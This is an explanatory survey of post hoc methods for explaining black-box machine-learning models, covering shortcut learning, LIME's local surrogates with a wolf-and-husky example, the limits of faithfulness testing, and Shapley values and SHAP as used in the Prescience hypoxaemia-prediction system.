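# Explaining black-box machine-learning models: the methods of 2022 and how they have held up

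## What a black-box model is and how explanations were meant to help

A black-box model is a machine-learning model whose reasoning from input to output people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Hospitals, banks and courts use such models to read scans, score loan applicants and estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Explanation methods are meant to show why a model gave a particular answer, or how it behaves in general. In 2022 researchers had several families of these methods but no settled way to tell whether an explanation was right.

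### How a model learns, and why nobody can read the result

Training starts from examples, each with the right answer (the label) attached. For a skin-cancer classifier, an example is a photograph of a lesion and the label is "benign" or "malignant". A model's input variables are called its features. These are columns such as income in a table of loan applicants, or pixel values in a photograph. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 of these values.

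In *Techniques for Interpretability and Transparency of Black-Box Models* (2023), a doctoral thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Zhou explains that it is extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to write a rule that tells a cat from a dog given only a grid of pixel values. Developers therefore let the computer learn the boundary between the two from labelled examples. For images, they usually use a neural network, which consists of simple units in layers. As Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016) describes, each unit receives numbers from the layer below, combines them by a simple mathematical rule according to the strength of each connection, and passes the result up, until the top layer produces an answer. Training repeatedly compares that answer with the label and adjusts the strengths until most answers are right.

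The developer can print all those connection strengths, but the printout is useless as an explanation. A reader can check one line in a rule book without reading the rest, because it states a condition and a consequence. A single connection strength can't be interpreted this way, because what the network has learned is spread over millions of them. Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Columbia University, compared this with the equations that his program Eureqa finds, which usually have about a dozen parameters. Zhou also counts random forests and boosted trees as black boxes. These models combine the predictions of many decision trees, and although a person can follow one tree, they can't follow how all of them together produce a result.

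### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Developers normally hold back a random part of the data and test the model on it. A high score shows that the model has learned something that holds beyond its training examples, but not what it has learned. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. Test pictures from the same source have the same regularities, so a network using any of these rules would score well. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network did no better than random guessing, because it had learned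 position. A pattern like this, which predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task, is called a shortcut or spurious correlation.

MIT News' *Explained*, a July 2022 introduction to explanation methods, gives a medical example. A model might correctly classify a skin lesion as cancerous by relying on an unrelated mark that often appears in photographs of cancer. It could then miss the disease in a clinic where the mark is absent.

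The example is hypothetical, but the problem occurs in real models. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, downloaded 19,298 benign and 2,506 malignant images from a widely used public archive of skin lesions. Coloured calibration patches appeared in 8,973 of the benign images (46%) and in none of the malignant ones. The researchers trained a standard network on these data, then painted artificial skin over the patches in benign test images and pasted patches into 361 malignant ones. They found that the network relied partly on the patches to classify lesions as benign, and that the pasted patches significantly increased the number of cancers it misdiagnosed. Such shortcuts persist. *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) lists three that recur in skin-lesion data: the tone of the surrounding skin, the dark ring that a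 particular device leaves in the corners, and the ruler that clinicians lay beside lesions that worry them. It also cites an earlier experiment in which a classifier trained on images with the lesion erased still beat a benchmark calibrated to dermatologists.

Nauta and colleagues could run their test because they already knew about the patches. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) argued in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that nobody can list every possible artefact in advance for almost any other dataset. Much of the appeal of explanation methods was that they might reveal a shortcut nobody had thought to look for.

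People wanted to know how programs reached their decisions before deep learning existed. In the 1970s MYCIN, a program for diagnosing blood infections, could show which of its rules had contributed to a diagnosis, because people had written the rules by hand. Neural networks that learned from data could not explain their outputs in this way. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a network to steer a Humvee by having it learn from his own driving, and one day it swerved at a bridge. According to Scientific American, only extensive tests with different images showed him that the network had been using the grassy roadside as its guide. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, dates the research field to at least the early 1990s. Several groups took up the problem again from 2012, when a deep network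 far outperformed its rivals in a contest to classify photographs.

### The families of explanation in 2022

A local explanation accounts for one prediction, and a global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour as a whole. One way to explain a model globally is to fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it. Deep networks are so complex that they are hard to imitate well as a whole, and by 2022 most of the effort had gone into local methods. Most of these methods were also post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces the explanation after the model has been trained.

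**Feature attribution**, the most widely used family of explanation methods, scores each feature by its contribution to a prediction. For an image, the scores form a heat map, also called a saliency map. The family includes LIME, which fits a simple model to approximate the black box near one input, and SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

Attribution methods define "contribution" differently, so they can rank features differently even in a model that anyone can read. Zhou uses the formula y = 10x₁ + 5x₂ + 3. The gradient method scores a feature by how fast the output changes when that feature changes slightly, ∂y/∂xᵢ, which gives 10 for x₁ and 5 for x₂ for every input. The occlusion method scores a feature by how far the output falls when the feature is removed, usually by setting it to zero. For the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 4, where y is 33, removing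 x₁ lowers the output by 10 and removing x₂ lowers it by 20. So x₁ scores twice as high as x₂ by the gradient method and half as high by occlusion. Both results are correct, because the methods measure different properties. The occlusion scores also depend on the baseline, here zero, and would change with a different one. Zhou and colleagues argue that each method computes a mathematical property of the model, and that calling this property "importance" needs its own justification.

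**Counterfactual explanations** show a changed version of the input that would have received a different output. Someone refused a loan might learn that a higher income or credit score would have led to approval.

**Training-data attribution**, or sample importance, estimates how much each training example affected a prediction. It is useful when a prediction looks irrational, because the cause may be a data-entry error in one example, which the developer can correct before retraining.

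These three are the local families in the MIT introduction. **Concept-based explanations**, one of two other families, describe a model in terms of ideas that people chose, such as "stripes". Researchers look for those ideas in the network's internal workings. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) searched a melanoma network and found separate units for reddened skin, blue plasters and measuring scales. The network used the unit for scales slightly more for "melanoma" than for other diagnoses.

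**Readable models**, such as a short list of rules or a sum with few terms, are simple enough to follow without a separate explanation. Rudin argued that they should replace black boxes wherever the stakes are high. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) cautioned that "interpretable by design" is a claim that needs testing. For example, researchers had treated the attention scores inside language networks as built-in explanations until experiments cast doubt on that use.

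### Two meanings of "black box"

The term "black box" means different things for models and for methods. A black-box model is one that people cannot follow. Rudin distinguishes functions too complicated for any human to comprehend from functions that a company owns and does not disclose. A black-box method uses only a model's inputs and outputs, as in black-box testing of software. One Scientific American article called this the "observer approach", which means experimenting on the system and inferring its behaviour from the results.

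A hospital that has trained its own deep network has a black-box model, but it has access to every connection strength and can use methods that examine the network's internals. An outsider studying a company's secret scoring formula can only submit cases and record the scores, even if the formula is just a sum of ten terms. Zhou notes that most explanation methods need only inputs and outputs, but several well-known ones need more. Some need gradients, which require access to the model's internal calculations. Others need activations, the numbers that the network's units produce for a given input.

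| Kind of explanation | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Occlusion, LIME and the general form of SHAP | Inputs and outputs |
| Counterfactuals | Inputs and outputs; gradients can speed up the search |
| Gradient heat maps | Gradients |
| Grad-CAM, a heat-map method for image networks | Gradients and internal activations |
| Concept-based explanation | Internal activations and usually examples of each concept |
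| Training-data attribution | The training data, usually with gradients or repeated retraining |
| Readable models | The model itself |

### What people hoped to do with explanations

Debugging was the most established use of explanations. A developer who sees the heat map highlight a watermark instead of a tumour can repair the model or discard it. People who act on predictions, such as doctors, were also increasingly using explanations to decide when to trust a prediction, although Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT warned in the same MIT News article that explanations make people overconfident. A newer hope was that explanations would help with scientific discovery. A model that outperforms clinicians at finding cancer may be faulty, or it may have picked up an early sign of disease unknown to medicine, and an explanation might help show which.

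The last use was to give reasons to the people affected by a decision. Banks in many countries must by law say why they refused a loan, as the Cambridge researcher Zoubin Ghahramani pointed out to Scientific American, but a deep network might be unable to supply the reason.

### The circularity problem

All four uses require the explanation to be true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg separate two qualities that are easy to confuse. An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model actually reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces a person. They imagine a system that highlights parts of a text as its "reasons", choosing random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the explanations that highlight meaningful words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how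 the model works. Helping users therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. Agreement with experts doesn't prove it either, because a model can reach the same diagnosis as a doctor by relying on the watermark.

An explanation is hard to check against the model's real workings. As Yilun Zhou told MIT News, users want an explanation because they don't know how the model works, so the check is circular. Explanations also lack the labels that make a prediction's accuracy easy to measure.

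Researchers therefore fall back on indirect tests. One of the most popular, comprehensiveness, removes the highest-scoring feature, then the two highest, and so on until nothing is left, and averages the fall in the model's output:

κ = 1/(L+1) × Σ [f(x) − f(x⁽ˡ⁾)], summed from l = 0 to L

Here f(x) is the output for the full input, L is the number of features and x⁽ˡ⁾ is the input without its l highest-scoring features. A larger κ is taken to mean a better explanation. Zhou points out that deleting words from a film review soon leaves fragments such as "The is", which are unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response to them may mean little. The test can also mislead when words are redundant. If either of two words is enough to trigger a prediction and both are present, deleting the first changes nothing, so the test wrongly marks that word as useless.

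Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help. Zhou's example is a hashing function, which turns a file of any length into a short code and is designed to be impossible to reverse. An attribution method can correctly show whether flipping each bit of the file would flip each bit of the code, but the reader still won't know which files produce which codes.

The circularity is probably least troublesome in debugging. If a heat map highlights a coloured patch, a developer can test the explanation by pasting the patch into other images and watching the output, much as Nauta and colleagues did. This tests only what the explanation shows, so it won't reveal a shortcut that the heat map misses. Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any method would ever be strictly faithful, and proposed asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

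### Use in 2026

The methods of 2022 remain in everyday use. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, call SHAP and LIME the two most widely adopted post hoc techniques, though the adoption chart they reproduce counts GitHub stars, which measure programmers' interest. A typical application is *Stage-specific cancer survival prediction enriched by explainable machine learning* (2026), which used SHAP to find patterns across all patients and LIME to examine the individuals with the lowest predicted chance of survival. The methods seem to be used less in scientific discovery. For *Rule of Thumb* (2026), researchers had language models screen the abstracts of 1,151 scientific articles for explanations used to form new hypotheses. They found 56, of which 39 relied on SHAP, but they say the review was not thorough. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*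 (2026), a thesis from November, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem: researchers judge it by proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

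## Wolves, huskies and snow: explaining one prediction with a simple local model

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", explains one prediction by fitting a small, readable model to the black box's behaviour around that input. It relies on the fact that a function too complicated to summarise as a whole may still be close to a straight line near any one point. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method, and more than 21,000 papers had cited the paper by January 2025, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants.

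### How LIME works

LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise. In a text these are words. In an image they are superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. In a table they are usually ranges, so an explanation might report that it matters that a patient's age is between 50 and 65. A string of ones and zeros records which parts are present, and the original input is all ones. LIME then takes four steps:

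1. It makes many altered copies of the input by switching off parts at random, for example by deleting words or greying out patches.
2. It runs the black-box model on each copy and records the output.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from the ones and zeros. The coefficients of this surrogate are the explanation.

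Formally, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]²

Here x is the input, f is the black-box model, z is an altered copy and z′ is its string of ones and zeros. L adds up the surrogate's squared errors, each multiplied by the weight πₓ(z). That weight comes from an exponential kernel:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the copy and the original, and the width σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. A small σ restricts the explanation to close neighbours, while a large one gives distant copies nearly as much weight as close ones.

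The term Ω keeps the surrogate short. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for surrogates with at most K non-zero coefficients and to infinity for all others, so K is the largest number of words or patches the reader will see. Finding the best K parts exactly is computationally intractable, so LIME picks K parts with the lasso, a regression technique that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refits their coefficients by ordinary least squares. A small K makes the explanation easier to read but leaves out any part that ranks just below the cutoff.

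On a 2016 laptop, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest with 5,000 copies took under three seconds, and explaining one image for a large neural network took about ten minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out two limits. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no set of patches can explain why, because the tint covers the whole image. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear surrogate will be faithful.

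### A worked example with snow and ears

Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that a photograph shows a wolf, and LIME has divided the picture into just two parts, the snow and the animal's ears. There are four possible copies:

| Snow | Ears | Output for "wolf" |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | Shown | 0.9 |
| Shown | Hidden | 0.8 |
| Hidden | Shown | 0.2 |
| Hidden | Hidden | 0.4 |

If all four copies have equal weight, each part's coefficient is the average change in output when that part appears. Snow adds 0.7 when the ears are visible and 0.4 when they are hidden, so its coefficient is 0.55. The ears add 0.1 when the snow is visible and subtract 0.2 when it is hidden, so their coefficient is −0.05. According to this explanation, the ears count slightly against "wolf".

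Now suppose LIME leaves out the last copy because it is too far from the original. Three copies remain, and a surrogate with two coefficients and a constant fits them exactly. The coefficient is 0.7 for snow and 0.1 for ears, so the ears now count in favour of "wolf".

Both calculations are correct. The ears have opposite effects with and without snow, but a linear surrogate gives them a single coefficient, so its sign depends on the neighbourhood. With the exponential kernel, and D² equal to the number of hidden parts, the coefficient is positive for kernel widths below about 1.2 and negative for larger widths.

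The equal-weight surrogate also gives 0.825 for the unaltered photograph, although the model's output is 0.9. LIME's objective does not require the two to agree, even at the input being explained.

### The husky experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether such explanations help people spot a fault. They chose its 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

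The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine-learning course. Two of the ten were wrong, a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and judged whether each student had named snow or the background as something the classifier might be using.

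| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the experiment had no control group that answered twice without seeing explanations, so some of the change may have come from a second look at the pictures or from being asked again. The fault was also easy to find. The researchers had planted it, snow takes up much of a photograph, and both mistakes pointed to it. Twelve students had named it without any help. Later experiments with X-rays tested the harder case, in which users don't know what shortcut to look for.

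### Choosing between two text classifiers

A second experiment examined an accidental fault in a classifier trained to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of messages from online discussion groups. LIME's explanations showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

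The researchers trained a second version after removing many of these words by hand. They then collected 819 web pages on each subject to test the two classifiers outside the newsgroups.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. Crowd workers with basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning compared explanations from the two classifiers side by side. Each worker saw six messages, with up to six highlighted words per explanation, and 100 people took part in each version of the experiment. They were good at picking the cleaned classifier, and did better with LIME than with a simpler method that keeps deleting the most influential word until the prediction changes. But every group saw explanations,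 so the experiment didn't measure how well people would have chosen from the messages and predictions alone.

Other crowd workers improved the original classifier by marking words in the explanations that seemed irrelevant to religion. The researchers deleted those words and retrained. After three rounds of under four minutes each, the resulting classifiers were much more accurate on the web pages, which the workers had never seen.

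### From single explanations to the whole model

Nobody can read an explanation for every message, so Ribeiro and colleagues also proposed a way to choose which ones to show, called submodular pick. It puts the explanations in a grid W, with a row for each message and a column for each word. The importance of word j is the square root of its total score:

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|)

The value of a set of explanations is the summed importance of all the words that appear in it at least once. The algorithm repeatedly adds the message whose explanation increases this value most. Suppose "posting" and "host" explain messages A and B, while "God" and "church" explain message C. Once the algorithm has picked A, B would add no value, so it picks C. "Submodular" refers to this pattern of diminishing returns, which guarantees that the step-by-step choice achieves at least 63% of the best possible value. In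 the crowd experiment, people chose the better classifier more often when submodular pick selected the messages than when they were selected at random.

A varied set of explanations can show which words a model uses in some predictions. Readers tend to assume that it uses similar words in the same way in all of them. *ExSum* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) tested that assumption by turning such impressions into explicit rules. Its first case was a film-review classifier explained with SHAP, an attribution method based on game theory. In one review, "memorable" scored 0.48 towards "positive", while "for" scored close to zero. A reader might conclude that strongly positive words matter a lot and that filler words don't.

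ExSum, short for "explanation summary", expresses the first half of this as a rule: every word more positive than "memorable" scores between 0.48 and 1. It then measures the rule's coverage, validity and sharpness. Coverage is the share of all words to which the rule applies, here 1.6%. Validity is how often the rule is right when it applies, here only 3.1%. Sharpness measures how narrow the predicted range is, based on how rarely a randomly chosen word's score would fall inside it, and here it was 99.8%. Making the rule right 90% of the time required widening the range to between −0.01 and 1, which cut sharpness to 28.6% and made the rule almost uninformative. The belief about filler words did better but was still wrong for more than a third of them.

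Reading more explanations was of limited help. Only one of the rules that the researchers derived from ten explanations was right more than 80% of the time. Submodular pick generally reduced validity, because it selects for variety and so under-represents common words. So although its selections helped crowd workers compare two classifiers, they are a poor sample for judging how one classifier typically behaves.

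The second case used LIME on a model that predicts whether two questions mean the same thing. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah expected a word that appears in both questions to get a similar score in each. When the model predicted "different", the two scores were within 0.07 of each other about 90% of the time. When it predicted "same", a margin of 0.18 was needed to cover the same share of cases.

Writing a full set of rules took about three hours per model, so ExSum is slow. It also doesn't test whether the attribution scores it uses are faithful. Its main benefit is that it measures how little a few explanations reveal. Zhou told Zewe (2022), in *Unpacking black-box models*, that the framework makes clear "what we don't know" about a model as well as what we do.

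### Why two runs can disagree

LIME chooses at random which parts of the input to switch off, so a second run on the same prediction fits the surrogate to different copies and can produce different scores. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable, but the scores still depend on which seed was chosen.

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then explained the same 120 predictions repeatedly. LIME's scores were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than those of KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that also relies on sampling, but KernelSHAP had the advantage of about 12 times as many model evaluations per explanation. Patel also replaced exact ages with coarse bins to see whether the score for age would change. In four of six conditions, LIME's score moved no more than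 it did when nothing had changed. Someone who compared two single runs could easily have mistaken that noise for a real effect.

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, proved that LIME's scores for an image settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows. The number of copies their proof requires rises with the seventh power of the number of patches. This is a worst-case bound, but it suggests that how LIME divides an image could matter a great deal.

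An experiment on scanned documents supports this. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) explained a classifier of invoices, budgets and forms, changing only the method of dividing the page into regions. They measured how well the ranking of regions agreed between runs, where 1 means identical rankings, and R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate reproduced.

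| How LIME divides the page | Agreement between runs | R² of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels (LIME's default) | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Boxes around printed text | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| Plain 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |

How the image was divided also affected whether LIME could expose a shortcut. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes that reveal their class, and earlier studies had found that classifiers rely on them. LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region in 15 of 60 documents. For those 15, LIME with SLIC superpixels put the code among the top five regions only five times. In the other ten, the code's average rank was about 39, so a reader of the explanation would almost certainly have missed it. The comparison is somewhat one-sided, because the researchers chose the 15 documents by the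 text-box result. Still, it shows why LIME's success with snow may not carry over to a small mark, which a superpixel can merge with blank paper.

Explanations can also change when the input changes slightly. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) added small amounts of noise to records on food security in Madagascar. On a scale where 1 means an unchanged explanation, LIME scored between 0.66 and 0.76. SHAP scored 0.90 and 0.98 on two tree-based models but slightly lower than LIME on a neural network. The study used only 253 records, so its results are a weak guide to other data.

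### How large should the neighbourhood be?

Even a repeatable explanation may mislead, because it still depends on the kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, studied this dependence in the simplest case, where the black box is itself linear. For a slightly simplified version of LIME for tables, they proved that each coefficient is, on average, proportional to the model's true slope for that feature, so features that the model ignores get an average coefficient of zero.

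The constant of proportionality is less reassuring, because it differs between features and depends on the width. In the function f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, both features matter equally, but with a width of 1, LIME gave them coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1. When Garreau and von Luxburg reduced the width to 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation while the first stayed. They advised against reading much into the size of the coefficients.

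Although LIME is supposed to be local, its kernel can be too narrow. If only copies almost identical to the original carry any weight, the surrogate has no variation to learn from. Gaudel and colleagues (2022), in *s-LIME*, found that a width of 0.1 drove every coefficient to zero on a dataset of wines. If the kernel is very wide, one straight line has to describe the whole model. The default for images is fairly wide. By Garreau and Mardaoui's formula, a copy with half its patches replaced still has about half the weight of the original.

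Their analysis also covers models that need several parts at once. Suppose a detector outputs 1 only if it sees a complete shape that extends over p patches. With a wide kernel, each patch gets a score of about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹. If the shape covers four patches, each scores about 0.125, even though hiding any one of them would change the output from 1 to 0. A reader who took these scores as the effect of removing each patch would underestimate that effect eightfold.

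Nobody has found a generally accepted rule for choosing the width. *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists the choice of width among LIME's main limitations, and reports that LIME has difficulty identifying the variables that matter locally when a model follows different rules in different regions.

### Remedies in 2025 and 2026

The simplest remedy is to run LIME several times. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) ran it 20 times for each example in a case study. Repetition reveals and reduces sampling noise, but it doesn't change the effects of the kernel or the choice of parts. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) offers a way to check whether features keep the same order across runs, though the result depends on how clearly separated two features' scores must be to count as ordered.

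Other researchers have changed the copies or the surrogate. *Green LIME* (2025) replaces random sampling with copies chosen using the statistical theory of experimental design. *ABLE* (2025) fits its surrogate to pairs of inputs that lie close together on opposite sides of the model's decision boundary. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the straight line with a tree, which can represent cases like the ears, where one part's effect depends on another. Knab and colleagues warn that fixing one problem can worsen another. For instance, an explanation that fits the neighbourhood better may take longer to compute.

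Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, address the mismatch that gave 0.825 instead of 0.9 in the snow example. They require the surrogate to reproduce the model's output exactly at the input being explained, using at most k features. They then ask how often the explanation misleads. For example, an explanation might attribute a loan approval to an income above $65,000 and low debt. If the model would refuse 2% of similar applicants who meet both conditions, the explanation has a "relevance error" of 0.02.

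Minimising this error directly is intractable for neural networks, so the researchers minimise the surrogate's ordinary prediction error instead. They proved that the relevance error is at most a fixed multiple of the prediction error. For five features, that multiple ranges from about 4.8 in a broad neighbourhood to 1.3 in a tight one. In their experiments, the new explanations consistently had lower relevance error than LIME's, even when the researchers varied the number of features, the size of the neighbourhood and the number of samples. LIME sometimes had lower prediction error because its surrogate doesn't have to match the model's output at the original input. The new method was designed to reduce relevance error, so its lower relevance error doesn't show that it would help people understand a model better. The user must still choose how local the explanation should be.

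## Low blood oxygen during surgery: dividing a prediction among its causes with Shapley values

Anaesthetists try to prevent hypoxaemia, a shortage of oxygen in the blood that can harm the heart and brain, but the usual monitor shows a fall in oxygen only once it has begun. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) described Prescience, a system that estimates the risk of hypoxaemia over the next five minutes and displays the factors behind the estimate. Prescience divides each prediction among those factors using Shapley values, the game-theory rule behind SHAP. The journal version appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2018.

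### Five anaesthetists with and without help

The researchers used records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals between 2012 and 2014, and counted an oxygen saturation of 92% or lower as hypoxaemia. They trained a boosted model of 1,242 decision trees on about eight million moments during surgery. Each moment had 3,905 features, including monitor readings, drug doses, ventilator settings and the patient's age and weight. Before surgery began, a second model estimated the risk of hypoxaemia at any point in the operation.

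In one example, the display showed the odds of hypoxaemia as 2.4 times normal, the product of four multipliers: 1.9 for a high body mass index, 1.4 for a low tidal volume (the amount of gas exhaled per breath), 0.75 for a normal pulse and 1.2 for everything else. An anaesthetist can't change a patient's weight during an operation but may be able to correct the low tidal volume.

To test the system, five practising anaesthetists estimated the risk of hypoxaemia in recorded procedures. They used Prescience for about half the cases and had only the original data for the rest, so nobody judged the same case twice. The researchers scored the estimates by AUC, which measures how well they rank the cases that led to hypoxaemia above those that didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

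| Task | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery (198 cases) | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes (523 moments) | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The anaesthetists clearly made better estimates with Prescience's help, but the experiment can't show whether the explanations contributed, because no group saw the predicted risk without its explanation. The anaesthetists would have done better still by copying the predicted risk. Lundberg and colleagues noted that when the anaesthetists moved away from Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The explanations may have led them to accept good estimates, led them to reject some, or made no difference.

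The test cases were also unusual. Hypoxaemia followed in about half of the cases in the first task and a third in the second, and the researchers left out moments when the oxygen level was ambiguous. Their estimate that anaesthetists could anticipate 30% of episodes instead of 15% has been widely repeated, but they assumed the 15% figure and extrapolated from these recordings.

Lundberg and colleagues called for trials during live surgery. The University of Washington's *Prescience interpretable machine learning system for predicting complications during surgery* (2018) reported that the team planned to refine the system before any use in operating rooms. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) reports that machine-learning models consistently outperform conventional clinical scores around surgery but have largely not been adopted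 at the bedside. SHAP has become the dominant way to explain these models. Research on hypoxaemia still relies on recorded cases, as in *Hypoxemia prediction in pediatric patients under general anesthesia using machine learning* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2026), a retrospective study of children.

### Averaging over every order

Dividing a prediction among features is difficult because a feature's contribution depends on which other features the model already has. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.10 when it has no information about a patient, 0.30 when it has only feature A, 0.20 when it has only feature B, and 0.60 when it has both. Together, the two features raise the predicted risk by 0.50.

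If A comes first, it adds 0.20 and B then adds 0.30. If B comes first, it adds 0.10 and A then adds 0.40. The Shapley value of a feature is its average contribution over all the orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| B, then A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time from the full input, would score A at 0.40 and B at 0.30. Those scores add up to 0.70 because each one includes the full extra 0.20 that appears only when A and B occur together. The Shapley value gives each feature half of that extra.

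With n features there are n! orders, but many of them repeat the same comparison, since it only matters which features came before i and not how they were arranged. The general formula groups them:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The value function v(S) is the model's prediction when only the features in S are present, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, this share is 1/3 when i comes first, 1/6 for each of the two features that could alone come before i, and 1/3 when i comes last.

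The main argument for this rule is that it is the only one with four properties:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the full prediction and the prediction with no features.
- Symmetry: two features that always add the same amount get the same score.
- Null effects: a feature that never adds anything gets zero.
- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two.

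Prescience applies the rule to the logarithm of the odds. Adding to this logarithm multiplies the odds, so the display shows multipliers.

### SHAP, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) noticed that six existing attribution methods, including LIME, all explain a prediction as a constant plus one score for each feature present. They proved that, among explanations of this form, only Shapley values have three properties closely related to the four above. One is that the constant and the scores must add up to the model's output. Another, consistency, is that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They named the scores SHAP, for "Shapley additive explanations".

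The husky example from the previous section shows how Shapley values differ from LIME. The output for "wolf" was 0.4 with both snow and ears hidden and 0.9 with both visible. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be revealed gives 0.55 for snow and −0.05 for the ears, the same scores as LIME with equal weights. But the Shapley explanation starts from 0.4, so its total is exactly 0.9, while LIME's surrogate gave 0.825.

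Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit in this way. They described a sickness score that is 5 when a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 when the patient has both, and 0 when the patient has neither. They asked 30 people to divide a score of 2 between the symptoms, and 52 others to divide a prize among three players. The answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the other methods. The participants already understood these tiny models, so the result doesn't show that SHAP helps people understand a black box. The sickness score also shows how easily a Shapley value can be misread. When a patient has both symptoms, curing the fever would raise the score from 2 to 5, even though each symptom has a Shapley value of +1.

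The exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each feature added. Thirty features already have more than a billion subsets. KernelSHAP avoids most of this work by sampling subsets and fitting a linear surrogate, as LIME does, but with a particular weight for each altered copy:

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

M is the number of features, k is how many of them are present in the copy z′, and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. With ten features, a copy with one or nine present has a weight of 0.1, while a copy with five has a weight of about 0.0014. KernelSHAP therefore gives the most weight to copies with very few features or nearly all of them, whereas LIME's kernel favours only the nearly complete copies. The full and empty copies have infinite weight in KernelSHAP, which forces the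 surrogate to match the model exactly at both.

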